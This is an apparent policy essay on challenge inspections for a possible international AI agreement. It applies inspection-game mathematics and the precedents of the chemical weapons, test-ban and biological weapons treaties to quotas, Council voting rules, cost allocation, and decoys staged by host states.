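These figures all assume that each suspicious site is equally likely to be the real one. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) shows that when sites differ in value, a bigger budget can reduce the chance of catching a violator. Suppose two sites are worth 10 and 6 to a violator, and an inspection at either lowers its payoff by 10. The paper's formulas imply that if inspectors can make 0.39 visits on average, they should watch only the richer site. The violator still goes there, and they catch it 39 per cent of the time. If they can make 0.41 visits, the richer site is no longer more attractive to the violator, which picks each site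 half the time, and they catch it only about 20 per cent of the time.

This is less bad than it sounds, because the violator settles for the less valuable site half the time and its expected gain falls slightly, from 6.1 to 5.95. But it means the number of violations caught is a poor measure of whether a quota is large enough.

### Dresher's inspection game

Inspectors must also decide when to inspect. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), which appeared while the test-ban talks were deadlocked over the number of inspections, tre ​ats this choice as a game between an inspector and a state that may cheat. The inspector has q inspections to use over n periods, where q is less than n. The periods can be months or events such as unexplained tremors.

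In each period the inspector decides whether to use an inspection, and the host decides at the same time whether to violate. The host intends only one violation. It sees every inspection, so it always knows how many are left. An inspection in the same period as the violation always detects it, and the game ends.

The most general solution is in von Stengel (2016), *Recursive Inspection Games*. For a single violation, let G(n, q) be the host's expected gain when both sides play as well as they can. If no inspections remain, the host can violate safely, so G(n, 0) = 1. If there are at least as many inspections as periods, the inspector can come every time, the host obeys, and G is 0. In every other case, the host's gain depends on what both sides do in the current period:

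| | Host obeys | Host violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector comes | G(n − 1, q − 1) | −b |
| Inspector stays away | G(n − 1, q) | 1 |

If one of the host's options were better than the other, it would simply take that one. The inspector therefore comes with a probability p that makes them equally good:

G(n, q) = p × G(n − 1, q − 1) + (1 − p) × G(n − 1, q) = (1 − p) − bp.

This equation is recursive, so the answer for n periods follows from the answers for n − 1. In an example with two periods, one inspection and b = 1, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p. If the host obeys in the first period, it gains 1 later if the inspection has been used and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is p. If it violates in the first period, its expected gain is 1 − 2p. The two are equal when p = 1/3, so the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, and the host's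 expected gain is also 1/3.

A fixed plan would do far worse. If the inspector always came in the same period, the host would violate in the other one and gain 1, three times as much as it can expect when the timing is random.

For any number of periods and inspections, the solution is

G(n, q) = C(n − 1, q) / S(n, q) and p = S(n − 1, q − 1) / S(n, q),

where S(n, q) = b^q + C(n, 1) × b^(q − 1) + … + C(n, q). When b = 1, S is just the number of ways to choose at most q of the n periods.

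By these formulas, the difference between three inspections and seven, the subject of the old dispute, is larger than a simple count of events covered suggests. With 12 unidentified Soviet events a year, near the middle of the American estimate for 1962, and b = 1, the host's expected gain in Dresher's game is 165/299, or 0.55, under three inspections and 330/3,302, or 0.10, under seven. Moving from three to seven therefore reduces the host's expected gain by more than four fifths, while covering a little more than twice as many events.

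An inspector using this method does not need to know how many violations the host has planned or whether some have already succeeded, which is useful because inspectors rarely know what they have missed. Von Stengel proved that the best probability p is the same in every case, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the host would have gained from it.

### Why an unused inspection deters

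With three periods, one inspection and b = 1, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused in the second period, the probability rises to 1/3. Overall, the inspection has a 1/4 probability of falling in the second period and a 1/2 probability of falling in the third.

The inspector has to save the inspection for the last period more often than for any other, because waiting is otherwise too safe for the host. A host that violates early risks the penalty, but one that waits until the last period and finds the inspection still unused can obey and lose nothing. With one inspection, the last period gets 1 + b times the probability of any other. If the year has twelve months and b is 4, the chance of inspection is 1/16 for each month from January to November and 5/16 for December.

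William Foster was therefore right in 1963 to want an inspection in reserve for late in the year. But an unused inspection deters violations only if the inspector might use it at any time. If the host knew that the last inspection would be held until December, it could safely violate in any earlier month once the others were used up.

Holding inspections in reserve is not always best, however. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* gives a counterexample to the maxim that a threat is more powerful than its execution. A company has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one in a river each day. Legal disposal costs half as much per load as getting caught. An inspector who can watch on only one day should do so on the first day with probability 1/2. This case differs from one in which a reserve works well because the company can offend every day and carries on after it is caught.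 Ferguson and Melolidakis consider von Stengel's version, in which the first detection ends the game, a better model of arms control. A reserve therefore makes more sense against one grave violation than against a stream of small ones.

The best timing also depends on how harm builds up. Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, studied an inspector who wants to find a violation as soon as possible after it begins. When a thorough check at the end of the year is guaranteed and harm grows steadily until detection, a single surprise inspection should come at a random time in roughly the first 63 per cent of the year. A later inspection would find the violation too little ahead of the year-end check. Under these conditions, a treaty with a full annual audit would have less need to hold inspections in reserve for December.

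### Announcing the odds

In Dresher's game one side's gain is the other's loss, but under a treaty a detected violation is bad for both sides because the host is penalized and the inspecting state learns that the agreement has failed. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, also noticed that an inspector may announce in advance how likely a visit is, while the host cannot openly threaten to break its word because it has promised to comply.

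Suppose the inspector commits to the same probability p as before and uses a device the host can check, such as a roulette wheel, to decide each time whether to inspect. At that probability the host does equally well by obeying or violating. If it chose to violate, the inspector could announce a slightly higher probability and make obeying the better choice. So in the solution, the host obeys while any inspections remain and violates once they run out.

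With two periods, one inspection and b = 1, suppose the inspecting side loses half as much from a detected violation as from an undetected one. Its expected loss is 2/3 without an announcement. An announcement lowers this to 1/3, although the inspector inspects just as often. The remaining loss comes entirely from the one-third of cases in which the inspector inspects in the first period and leaves the second uninspected.

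In the announced game, G(n, q) is also the probability that the inspections run out before the periods do. With twelve events and b = 1, this probability is 55 per cent for three inspections and 10 per cent for seven. So every violation in this game comes after the inspections have run out, even without decoys.

Such a commitment would be hard to keep. The host complies while inspections remain, so every visit finds nothing, and a government would soon ask why it was paying for them. Officials would also have to keep to the randomly chosen week even when a satellite image pointed to a different one. One compromise would be to schedule some visits at random and leave the rest to the inspectors' judgment.

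### What decoys and false alarms do to the models

Dresher's game has a fixed number of periods, although he warned that a state might tamper with the items or events from which inspectors draw their sample. If each suspicious event counts as a period, a host can add periods by staging decoys. Suppose it stages twelve, turning 12 periods into 24. With b = 1, its expected gain rises from 0.10 to 0.46 under a quota of seven inspections, and from 0.55 to 0.76 under a quota of three. The larger quota still holds the host to a smaller gain, but the difference between the two quotas shrinks from 0.45 to 0.30.

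The basic models also assume that inspectors make no mistakes. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish false alarms from missed violations. Their versions of Dresher's game allow any number of inspections when missed violations are the only possible error, but just one when false alarms are also possible, evidently because false alarms make the mathematics much harder.

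False alarms are central to *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002), which extends Diamond's model of a single surprise inspection. In this game, the host notices the inspection only if the inspector raises an alarm. If the alarm is false, the host learns that the only inspection has been used and violates at once. When the inspection is perfect, a violation lasts on average 37 per cent of the year before detection. By the paper's formulas, this rises to 39 per cent if an innocent host has a 20 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, and to 42 per cent if the chance is 50 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of missing a real violation has a larger effect, raising the average to 45 per cent.

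Decoys can do more harm than the false alarms in Rothenstein and Zamir's model. The model fixes the rate of false alarms in advance, whereas a host with decoys can choose it. The model also has only one place to inspect, so a false alarm never draws the inspector away from a violation somewhere else. And a host will notice a foreign team landing at its airport, so after every visit it knows that one fewer inspection remains, whether or not there was an alarm.

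Other models come a little closer to the problem of decoys. Deutsch and colleagues describe an earlier game with a limited number of suspicious events, in which the inspector chooses which ones to inspect, may announce the strategy, and may compensate a host that has committed no violation. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) combined announced inspections with false alarms and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the host still complies. Both models take the events or errors as given rather than having the host manufacture them.

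Von Stengel left several extensions for later work, including a game with a random number of "suspicious events". He also suggested that a treaty could fix how often inspections occur instead of how many there are, with a public device to make the draw. Decoys could not use up a quota, because there would be none. If the device selects 30 per cent of all events, the host faces a 30 per cent risk at every event, however many it has staged and however late in the year it is. By the earlier calculation, that risk deters a host whose loss from getting caught is at least 2.3 times its gain. This is the same as the alert rule, so decoys can still exhaust the inspectors unless there is a ceiling on inspections.

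Finally, all these games assume that everyone can tell when inspectors have found a violation. Ruckle doubted this would hold when the stakes were high. He expected a cheating state to close its airports or report an epidemic and, if that failed, to say that the inspectors were mistaken or that the treaty allowed the activity. His example was the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. American officials insisted for years that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Moscow denied this until the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation.

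### Rules for spending the quota

The inspecting side can keep a reserve of inspections on its own, so a treaty does not have to require one, and requiring one could do harm. Suppose a treaty allowed 20 inspections a year but no more than five in any quarter. A burst of decoys in March could use up only five inspections. But if 50 suspicious sites appeared that month, one of them real, inspectors would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching it, compared with 40 per cent if the whole quota were available. The inspecting side would do better to decide by private draw when to release its last few inspections, and to let strong evidence override the draw.

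Drafters must decide when the quota renews. Under a calendar-year rule, everyone knows that the right to inspect returns on 1 January. Inspectors can also make 20 visits in December and another 20 in January, which a host may reasonably regard as harassment.

A rolling limit of 20 visits in any twelve months prevents the winter burst, but it does not prevent exhaustion and can lengthen the wait for new inspections. Under a rolling limit, after its three Vienna Document inspections in March 2014, Russia would have owed no more until March 2015, instead of January 2015.

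A quota that refills gradually avoids both problems. A quota of three inspections a year would add one every four months, so after March 2014 Russia's neighbours would have regained a visit by July. At 20 a year, a new inspection would become available about every 18 days, leaving the host little time to finish a violation without risking inspection. The inspecting side could save unused inspections up to a limit. With a limit of ten and a quota of 20 a year, the host would never have to accept more than 30 in any twelve months.

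Letting unused inspections carry over has some value even in a treaty with a calendar-year quota. If they expire on 31 December, officials will be tempted to use them on weak leads, including decoys. Carry-over removes that pressure, but it also makes the threat of inspection at the end of the year less certain. In Dresher's game, an inspector who still has an inspection in the last period is sure to use it, because it can't be saved. With carry-over, the host can hope that the inspector will prefer to save it. Carry-over also needs a limit, or a rival could build up the right to a large number of inspections over a few quiet years.

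Extra inspections after a confirmed violation would reduce the host's expected gain mainly by raising the penalty b. In von Stengel's model, a detected violation ends the game, which can be interpreted as putting the violator under much closer surveillance. A treaty can require this explicitly, for instance by doubling the quota for three years and not counting the inspection that found the violation. With three inspections over twelve periods, raising b from 1 to 4 reduces the host's expected gain from 0.55 to 0.22. Adding two inspections a year while keeping b at 1 would reduce it only to 0.29.

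Such a rule places no burden on an honest state, and it makes each inspection in the quota a greater threat. It does not compensate an accuser for inspections used on decoys, because a decoy breaks no rule. It also requires somebody to have the authority to declare a violation confirmed without waiting years for the host to admit it.

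## Deciding who can stop a request: the Chemical Weapons Convention and its alternatives

Under the CFE Treaty, a state could refuse a challenge inspection on its own territory. An inspected state has no such right under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a worldwide ban that came into force in April 1997. Only a council of member states can stop a request, and only within 12 hours. The convention also sets no quota on how many challenge inspections a state may request or have to accept. Decoys therefore cannot exhaust a quota, but they can still use up inspectors, money and the patience of the governments that vote.

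### From the request to the site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member state can request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control. It sends the request at the same time to the Executive Council of 41 member states and to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

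In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, sets out what a request must contain. The accuser must state the country to be inspected, the inspectors' point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer it wants to send. It must also describe the suspected violation and give "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion.

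The Director-General immediately checks that the request is complete and helps the accuser supply anything missing. Article IX does not require a judgment on whether the suspicion is sound. Preparations then begin. The host must receive the request at least 12 hours before the team lands, and the Council has 12 hours from receiving it to stop the inspection. The Council's deliberations must not delay the team. Both periods can start when the request arrives, so in principle inspectors could land just as the Council's time runs out. If the Council does not intervene, the Director-General turns the request into a mandate for the team.

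Real travel would take longer. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a 2002 exercise in which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an invented United States request to inspect a chemical complex in a fictional country. The request reached the Director-General at 7.45 on a Monday morning. The Council met at one o'clock, which left it less than seven hours to decide. The team was to have 30 inspectors, but the only two airlines flying to the country each had ten free seats a day.

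The host can also delay the team after it lands. It may dispute the boundary of the site and keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours, so it has about five days between the notice and the first search. Asada cites experts who thought this delay acceptable because chemical weapons production leaves traces that are very hard to remove. An AI agreement could not rely on such traces, since an operator could probably stop a training run and erase its records in much less than five days.

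### Thirty-one votes to stop an inspection

The Council may stop an inspection only if three quarters of all its members, meaning at least 31 of 41, vote that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, but the threshold stays at 31 even if both have seats.

| Seats held by the two parties | Members who can vote | Share needed to stop the inspection | Members who can save it by not voting to stop it |
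|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 76% | 11 |
| One | 40 | 78% | 10 |
| Two | 39 | 79% | 9 |

A member that abstains or stays away in effect supports the inspection. If the Council fails to meet in time, which could easily happen, the inspection goes ahead. Tucker notes that many delegates were based in Brussels, not at the OPCW in The Hague, and might not get instructions from their governments within 12 hours.

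The invented case shows how little support an accuser needs. The United States had a seat on the Council and the fictional host did not, so 40 members could vote, and ten could keep the request from being stopped. The Council's eight European Union members, together with Canada and Japan, would have been enough.

### What the Council can do about decoys

The vote protects a state from a bad-faith request if the abuse is blatant enough to convince 31 governments, but it does very little against a host that stages decoys. A convincing decoy gives the accuser honest grounds for suspicion, so a request based on it is neither frivolous nor abusive. Asada expects the Council's debate to focus on whether a request has those faults. The accuser would win that debate, and inspectors would then visit the decoy, as the host intended.

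The host's friends would have no reason to object to visits to decoys either. They could let those visits go ahead and oppose only the request that mattered.

Staff would probably run out first. The workshop's scenario assumed an inspectorate of 200, so teams of 30 could carry out six challenge inspections at once only if routine inspections almost stopped.

After five visits that found nothing, though, the host could argue that a sixth request was abusive, and governments that had trusted the accuser might agree and vote to stop it. The host could make this argument after every challenge inspection, when the convention requires the Council to consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, should pay some of the cost. A long series of requests would also make the 12-hour deadline easier to meet, since governments expecting another request could send their delegates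 instructions in advance.

Even so, 31 votes are hard to get. Suppose both parties sit on the Council and five of the other 39 members would vote to stop the first inspection. If several empty visits raised that number to 25, opponents would still be six votes short. Empty visits are also more likely to make governments indifferent than hostile, and an indifferent government that abstains helps the accuser. Drafters could strengthen this protection by stating that an earlier inspection that found nothing is not in itself evidence of abuse.

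### The test-ban treaty: thirty votes to start one

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, completed in 1996, has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours of receiving the request. The accuser and the accused may join the debate but not vote. If both have seats, the accuser needs 30 of the other 49 votes, so 20 members can prevent the inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away.

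The four days give the host time to explain itself. The Director-General passes the request to the host within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. If the Council approves, the team must arrive no later than six days after the request. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires the team to start work within another 72 hours. The host may therefore have almost nine days' warning, compared with about five under the CWC.

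Once the inspection has begun, the treaty switches to a blocking vote. The team sends a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members, 26 of the 51, votes to end it. Drilling, however, needs 26 votes in favour.

The treaty has no annual quota, but it limits the number of inspections in practice because no state has to accept two at the same time. An inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can extend it by up to 70 more, so a decoy that drew a full inspection could protect every other site in the country from inspection for 130 days. Fewer than three inspections of that length fit into a year. The team can shorten the wait by reporting early and recommending that the inspection end, and the Council can overrule that recommendation only with a two-thirds majority. A better rule would let inspectors suspend work at one site when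 a stronger lead appears at another.

#### How the negotiators arrived at thirty

The number of Council votes needed for an inspection was the last major dispute of the negotiations, according to ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the Council voted to stop them, because evidence of a test could disappear during a long debate. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel were more worried about harassment and spying on military sites. They wanted inspections to require approval from two thirds or three quarters of the Council (34 or 39 members).

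The chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a simple majority in favour. American officials said they could live with that, but China insisted that an inspection was a matter of substance and needed more. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three fifths, or 31 votes. In August 1996 the United States agreed to 30, four more than a simple majority. Neither side appears to have derived the number from an estimate of how many requests would be false alarms. (A published draft AI treaty, which a later section tests, uses a majority vote.)

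Two earlier proposals would have dealt with decoys better than the final text does. Australia wanted the voting rule to depend on the evidence. If a request relied on data from the treaty's own sensor network, the inspection would go ahead unless two thirds of the Council objected. If it relied only on the accuser's national technical means, such as its satellites, two thirds would have to approve. Iran proposed a short first visit, with visual inspection and overflights, that only a three-quarters vote could stop. A longer, more intrusive search would then need two-thirds approval.

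### The dispute over biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate. From 1995 to 2001, member states tried to negotiate a protocol that would add inspections, but they disagreed about who could authorise them, among other things.

Ward (2004) reports in *The BWC Protocol* that Russia first proposed that only the Security Council should be able to authorise a challenge investigation. Russia and the other four permanent members each have a veto there, so any one of them could have stopped an investigation of itself or a friendly state. The Soviet Union had sought a similar veto over test-ban inspections in 1958. Russia later suggested a long review by technical experts and an advisory body of member states. Ward, a severe critic of the Russian position, sees these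 proposals as an attempt to protect an illegal weapons programme. He admits that the motives of China and Iran, which also wanted to restrict challenge inspections, were less clear.

Russia's later proposal also excluded evidence from defectors and other unauthorised sources. That would have made decoys more effective, because if two sites look the same from a distance, someone who has worked inside one may be the only person who can tell which is real.

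The member states never settled the matter. *Pressure Mounts at Protocol Negotiations* (Rissanen, 2001) reported that responses to suspected violations were still among the open issues in February 2001, with seven weeks of scheduled talks left. That July, the United States withdrew its support for a protocol. Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway because of several disputes that had little to do with inspections.

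### Which vote fails worse

Under a blocking vote, almost every request goes ahead, so decoys raise the total cost of inspections. Decoys also make an approving vote unreliable, because the accuser needs a new majority for each request and every empty visit makes that majority harder to win. Suppose ten sites look equally suspicious, one of them is real, and the host does not replace the decoys that inspectors clear. Under a blocking vote, inspectors can eventually visit all ten if they have the staff. If an approving council stops granting requests after four empty visits, inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of reaching the real site. A quota of four would give them the same chance, but nobody knows in advance how many empty visits a council will accept.

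Requiring the council to approve each request is easier to justify if inspectors can make only a few visits and the council can tell good requests from bad ones. Suppose the accuser requests all ten inspections, but inspectors can make only four and choose at random among the approved sites. If the council approves everything, the inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of reaching the real site. If the council has a 90 per cent chance of approving the real site and a 30 per cent chance of approving each decoy, the inspectors' chance rises to 84 per cent.

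However, the host can influence those probabilities. An honest state would use the test-ban treaty's 72 hours for explanations to try to clear up every false alarm, while a state with decoys would try to explain away the real site and leave questions about the decoys unanswered. If this reversed the two probabilities, so that the council approved inspection of the real site 30 per cent of the time and of each decoy 90 per cent, inspectors would have only a 13 per cent chance of reaching the real site, which is worse than with no vote at all.

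Requiring a vote to approve an inspection therefore seems to fail worse than requiring a vote to block one. A blocking rule wastes inspections, but the damage is visible and more staff can reduce it. If an approval vote goes wrong, inspectors may never visit the real site, and the council will have no way of knowing.

Iran's two-stage process would reduce the waste. Inspectors could make a brief first visit to each suspicious site unless a large majority objected, and that visit might be enough to expose many decoys. Governments would have to approve only the longer searches, and by then they would have an independent team's report as well as the accuser's evidence. Australia's idea would help against false accusations, since an accuser cannot easily invent readings from shared sensors. It would help less against decoys, because a host can try to stage activity that those sensors will detect.

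### Sixteen years without a request

All of this reasoning about the CWC vote is untested. No state had requested a challenge inspection by late 2013, according to Gade's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013). Robert Mathews, a defence scientist writing in Thakur and Haru, recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year in the early years.

Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, credits the absence of requests to trust among member states. But several members had publicly accused one another. At a review conference in 2003, the United States said it believed Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents, and it also named Sudan. Iran replied by accusing the United States of violations. Cuba had earlier made accusations about the American base at Guantánamo Bay. Gade also writes that nobody had asked for clarification through the OPCW,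 but Mathews reports that several states had used the clarification procedures.

Asada offers other explanations, mostly about the United States. An inspection that found nothing could make a guilty state look innocent, which would make action against it harder to justify. The accused state could also demand an inspection in return. This would be awkward for the United States, because a 1998 US law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention allows no refusal. A request might also reveal intelligence sources, and governments have to consider their wider relations with the state they accuse.

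These explanations fit the public accusations better than trust does. They are largely Asada's inferences, though, and he gives no example of a government that prepared a request and dropped it for one of these reasons. Deterrence could also explain why there were few requests, if the threat of inspection kept states from cheating, and the record is not enough to distinguish deterrence from the other explanations.

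Decoys would strengthen most of a government's reasons for not requesting an inspection. Inspecting a decoy publicly clears the host, and the request shows the host which evidence the accuser found convincing. Suppose a government assigns a value of G to finding a violation and a loss of C to an empty inspection. If it has to choose at random between one real site and d decoys, a single request is worth making only if G is greater than d × C. If G is ten times C, ten decoys are enough to remove the incentive to ask. The host would then protect its real site without using up any inspections, and no voting rule could prevent this because there would be no request to vote on.

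For 16 years any member could have harassed a rival by demanding any number of inspections, and stopping each one would have taken 31 votes, yet no member requested one. Evidently the political consequences of a request were enough to deter bad-faith accusers in that period, and they may have deterred honest ones as well.

Member states disagreed about how to respond. Britain argued that challenge inspections would deter violations better if states used them fairly often. India answered that entering another's house should not be a "casual, routine, repetitive activity". In 2000, South Africa suggested a technical inspection without the political weight of a challenge. Britain had proposed something similar in 1989, during the negotiations, but developing countries thought it too close to a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their industry. Asada suggested that a state make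 the first request to inspect a friendly state, to settle a technical question. Because the Convention has no quota, such a visit would not deprive another state of an inspection, as it could under the CFE Treaty.

European states had already stopped requiring an accusation before an inspection. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, a state that wanted to inspect another's military activities had to doubt its compliance and give reasons. The Vienna Document of 1994 dropped both conditions, and Asada thinks this was probably because requests had become routine. States went on to request inspections often enough to use up Russia's quota of three by March 2014. An AI agreement that made requests this easy would need a cap on inspections, and its drafters would have to keep decoys from using it up.

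## Deciding who pays: the accuser, the inspected state or the common budget

A state that must pay for inspections will probably request fewer of them, so a cost rule can partly replace a cap. Existing treaties split the cost among the inspecting state, the host and a budget funded by all members. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty also allow a financial penalty for a state that abuses its right to request inspections, but neither sets a charge for a host that provokes a request by staging a decoy.

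### What the treaties charge for

Under the CFE protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspecting state pays for its team's travel to the host country's point of entry and for the journey home. While the team is in the country, the host must provide or arrange meals, lodging, transport and any medical care, and supply fuel and servicing for the team's aircraft. The protocol makes the inspecting state pay only for the travel to and from the host country, so the host presumably pays for the rest.

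This division of costs favours long trips. A team that makes six inspections in ten days spreads the cost of one return journey over all six, while the host looks after up to nine inspectors and ten crew members throughout. An accuser can therefore check several decoys for little more than the price of checking one.

START I had an annex on settling accounts. According to the US State Department's *Settlement of Accounts* (2002), it covered certain goods and services that the inspecting side had to pay for. Under New START, the visiting side paid for servicing its own aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the newer treaty's verification rules as less costly and complex than those of START I.

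Between two states with equal quotas, it hardly matters who pays, because the bills nearly cancel out. More than eight months into New START's second year, the United States had made only two more inspections than Russia. If every inspection cost the same, charging the host instead of the visitor would have shifted the cost of only two inspections from the United States to Russia. The choice matters more in an agreement with many members, where a few states make most of the requests.

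The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a common budget. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the host to arrange lodging, meals, transport and interpreters for the inspectors, and the OPCW reimburses the host. The OPCW also pays for the fuel, security and servicing of any aircraft it owns or charters. The reimbursement covers only costs the inspection team incurs, so a factory that halts production during a visit apparently bears that loss.

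The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires an accuser to pay only one small cost, the stay of any observer it sends.

#### Penalties for bad requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to refrain from unfounded requests. Under Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Executive Council considers after a challenge inspection whether the host broke the convention, whether the request fell within the convention's scope and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If there was abuse, paragraph 23 requires the Council to examine whether the accuser should bear "any of the financial implications", but the Council doesn't have to impose a charge, and the article sets no amount. The article also doesn't require the Council to ask whether the host provoked the request.

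The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has stronger penalties. If its Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must decide whether to act against the accuser. It can charge the accuser for the treaty staff's preparations, or suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

The bill for a rejected request would probably be small, because the Council has to decide within four days and the staff can't spend much in that time. Suspension would be a heavier penalty, and a rich state could not avoid it by paying. These penalties apply only if the Council rejects the request as frivolous or abusive, not merely because it falls short of the 30 votes it needs.

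### Charging the accuser

Charging the accuser a fee for every inspection that finds nothing would deter a state that requests visits only to annoy a rival, provided the fee exceeds what the annoyance is worth to that state. But it would also make decoys more effective. In the earlier example, ten decoys were enough to remove the accuser's incentive to ask. If the fee doubles what an empty inspection costs the accuser, five are enough, which halves what the host has to spend on building them.

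Charging only for abuse, as the two treaties do, is better. An honest accuser with good evidence should not have to pay unless the council misjudges the request. Decoys make that mistake more likely because repeated empty visits can look like abuse. If the council then suspended the accuser's right to request inspections, the host's decoys would have stopped that accuser's requests altogether.

The council should therefore judge a request by what the accuser knew when making it. The test-ban *Protocol* makes this possible by requiring the accuser to submit all the data on which its request is based.

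Drafters could also borrow the test-ban treaty's rule for monitoring data, under which the common budget pays for a standard range of data and reports, and a state that wants more pays for the extra. Each member of an AI agreement could have three challenge inspections a year at common expense and pay for any others, with a refund if inspectors found a violation. A host facing ten possible accusers would have to stage at least 30 decoys to use up their free inspections. The host's friends could still request needless inspections at common expense, so the agreement would also need a limit on friendly inspections.

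### Drawing on the common budget

When all members share the cost, a poor state can request an inspection as easily as a rich one, but the host pays only a small share of the cost of the inspections it provokes. If, for example, an inspection costs $1 million and the host contributes 10 per cent of the budget, a decoy that triggers an inspection leaves the host paying $100,000 of the bill and the other members paying $900,000. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host would also get back what it spent on the inspectors' lodging.

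The common budget can also act as a quota that members never negotiated. If they set aside $20 million a year for challenge inspections at $1 million each, the money runs out after 20 visits, even if the treaty allows more. Under the test-ban treaty, the staff draft an annual budget and the Council submits it to a conference of all the members. A host and its allies could argue every year for a small inspection budget, which would look like thrift, and never have to oppose a visit to the real site.

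A separate reserve for challenge inspections would at least prevent a burst of decoys from using up the money for routine ones. Members could also agree in advance to top up the reserve whenever it fell below a set level. If they instead had to vote on extra money during a crisis, that vote would decide whether inspections continued, and it would have the same weaknesses as a vote to approve an inspection.

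Governments would probably insist on capping these payments, which would again limit the number of inspections. But a spending limit has an advantage over a limit on visits, because short inspections use up less of it. If inspectors could dismiss a decoy in an afternoon, they would have more money left for the next site.

### How large a charge on the host would have to be

Charging the host for staging makes decoys more expensive. If every decoy draws an inspection, the host gains from building one when

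V > B + sF.

Suppose a decoy costs the host B to build and uses up an inspection, which is worth V to the host. If inspectors find that the host staged the decoy, which happens with probability s, the host pays a charge F. The host's expected gain from the decoy falls to zero when F reaches (V − B)/s.

Suppose, for illustration, that the host has one real site among 100 suspicious ones, and that detection would leave it $1 billion worse off than getting away with the violation. Each inspection has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the real site, so diverting one to a decoy is worth $10 million to the host. If a decoy costs $1 million and there is a 20 per cent chance of a finding that triggers the charge, the charge must be $45 million for the decoy's expected cost to match its benefit.

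Making the host repay the cost of the wasted inspection would do almost nothing to deter decoys. If the inspection costs $1 million, repayment adds $200,000 to the host's expected cost of using a decoy that brings it $10 million.

In practice, inspectors will not visit every decoy. With 20 inspections for 100 sites, they visit one decoy in five, so the host has to build five decoys, for $5 million, to use up one inspection. The charge can therefore be lower than if inspectors visited every decoy.

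| Probability of a finding after a visit | Charge needed if every decoy draws an inspection | Charge needed if one in five does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $180 million | $100 million |
| 20% | $45 million | $25 million |
| 50% | $18 million | $10 million |
| 100% | $9 million | $5 million |

The first few decoys beyond the number of sites inspectors can visit are the most valuable, because a decoy lowers the chance of inspectors reaching the real site more when there are fewer suspicious sites. A moderate charge therefore limits the number of decoys without preventing them. With 20 inspections and no charge, the host in this example would keep building until there were about 141 suspicious sites, when another decoy would no longer be worth $1 million. Inspectors would then have a 14 per cent chance of reaching the real site. A $25 million charge, with a 20 per cent probability of a finding, would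 stop the host at 100 sites and raise that chance to 20 per cent. Raising it to 40 per cent would require a charge of about $87 million.

A treaty could avoid having to prove anything by charging the host for every inspection that finds nothing. The charge would then be certain, so $9 million per inspection would be enough to deter decoys even if every decoy drew an inspection. But an honest state that received 20 visits to puzzling, lawful sites would owe $180 million a year, and its rivals could harass it by requesting more inspections to increase the bill.

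### Who could prove staging?

An inspection can show that a suspicious site is innocent without showing why it looked suspicious. The host may have staged it as a decoy, or it may be a lawful project that the host wanted to keep secret. Charging the host for staging requires someone to tell these cases apart.

Inspectors are the obvious people to collect the evidence, but existing rules would hinder them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection's sole purpose is to establish facts about possible non-compliance. The test-ban *Protocol* forbids inspectors to seek or document information clearly unrelated to their purpose. The chemical convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets inspectors interview staff, but only with the host's representatives present. Those representatives may object to questions they consider irrelevant, and would surely object to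 one about who ordered the building and why.

A treaty would first have to prohibit staging. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* comes close, since it forbids states from interfering with its verification system or with other states' national technical means. A lawyer could argue that a decoy interferes with both, but the host could answer that it had only done something lawful on its own territory, and might well win. An AI agreement should explicitly prohibit states from staging activity to attract an inspection, and the inspectors' mandate should include the question of whether a state has done so.

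The accuser may have better evidence than the inspectors, such as an intercepted message, but using it could expose the source. Few governments would give up a good source to recover one inspection. A political council is also a poor judge of motive. A small panel of technical experts, chosen in advance by the members and excluding nationals of both sides, would be more credible.

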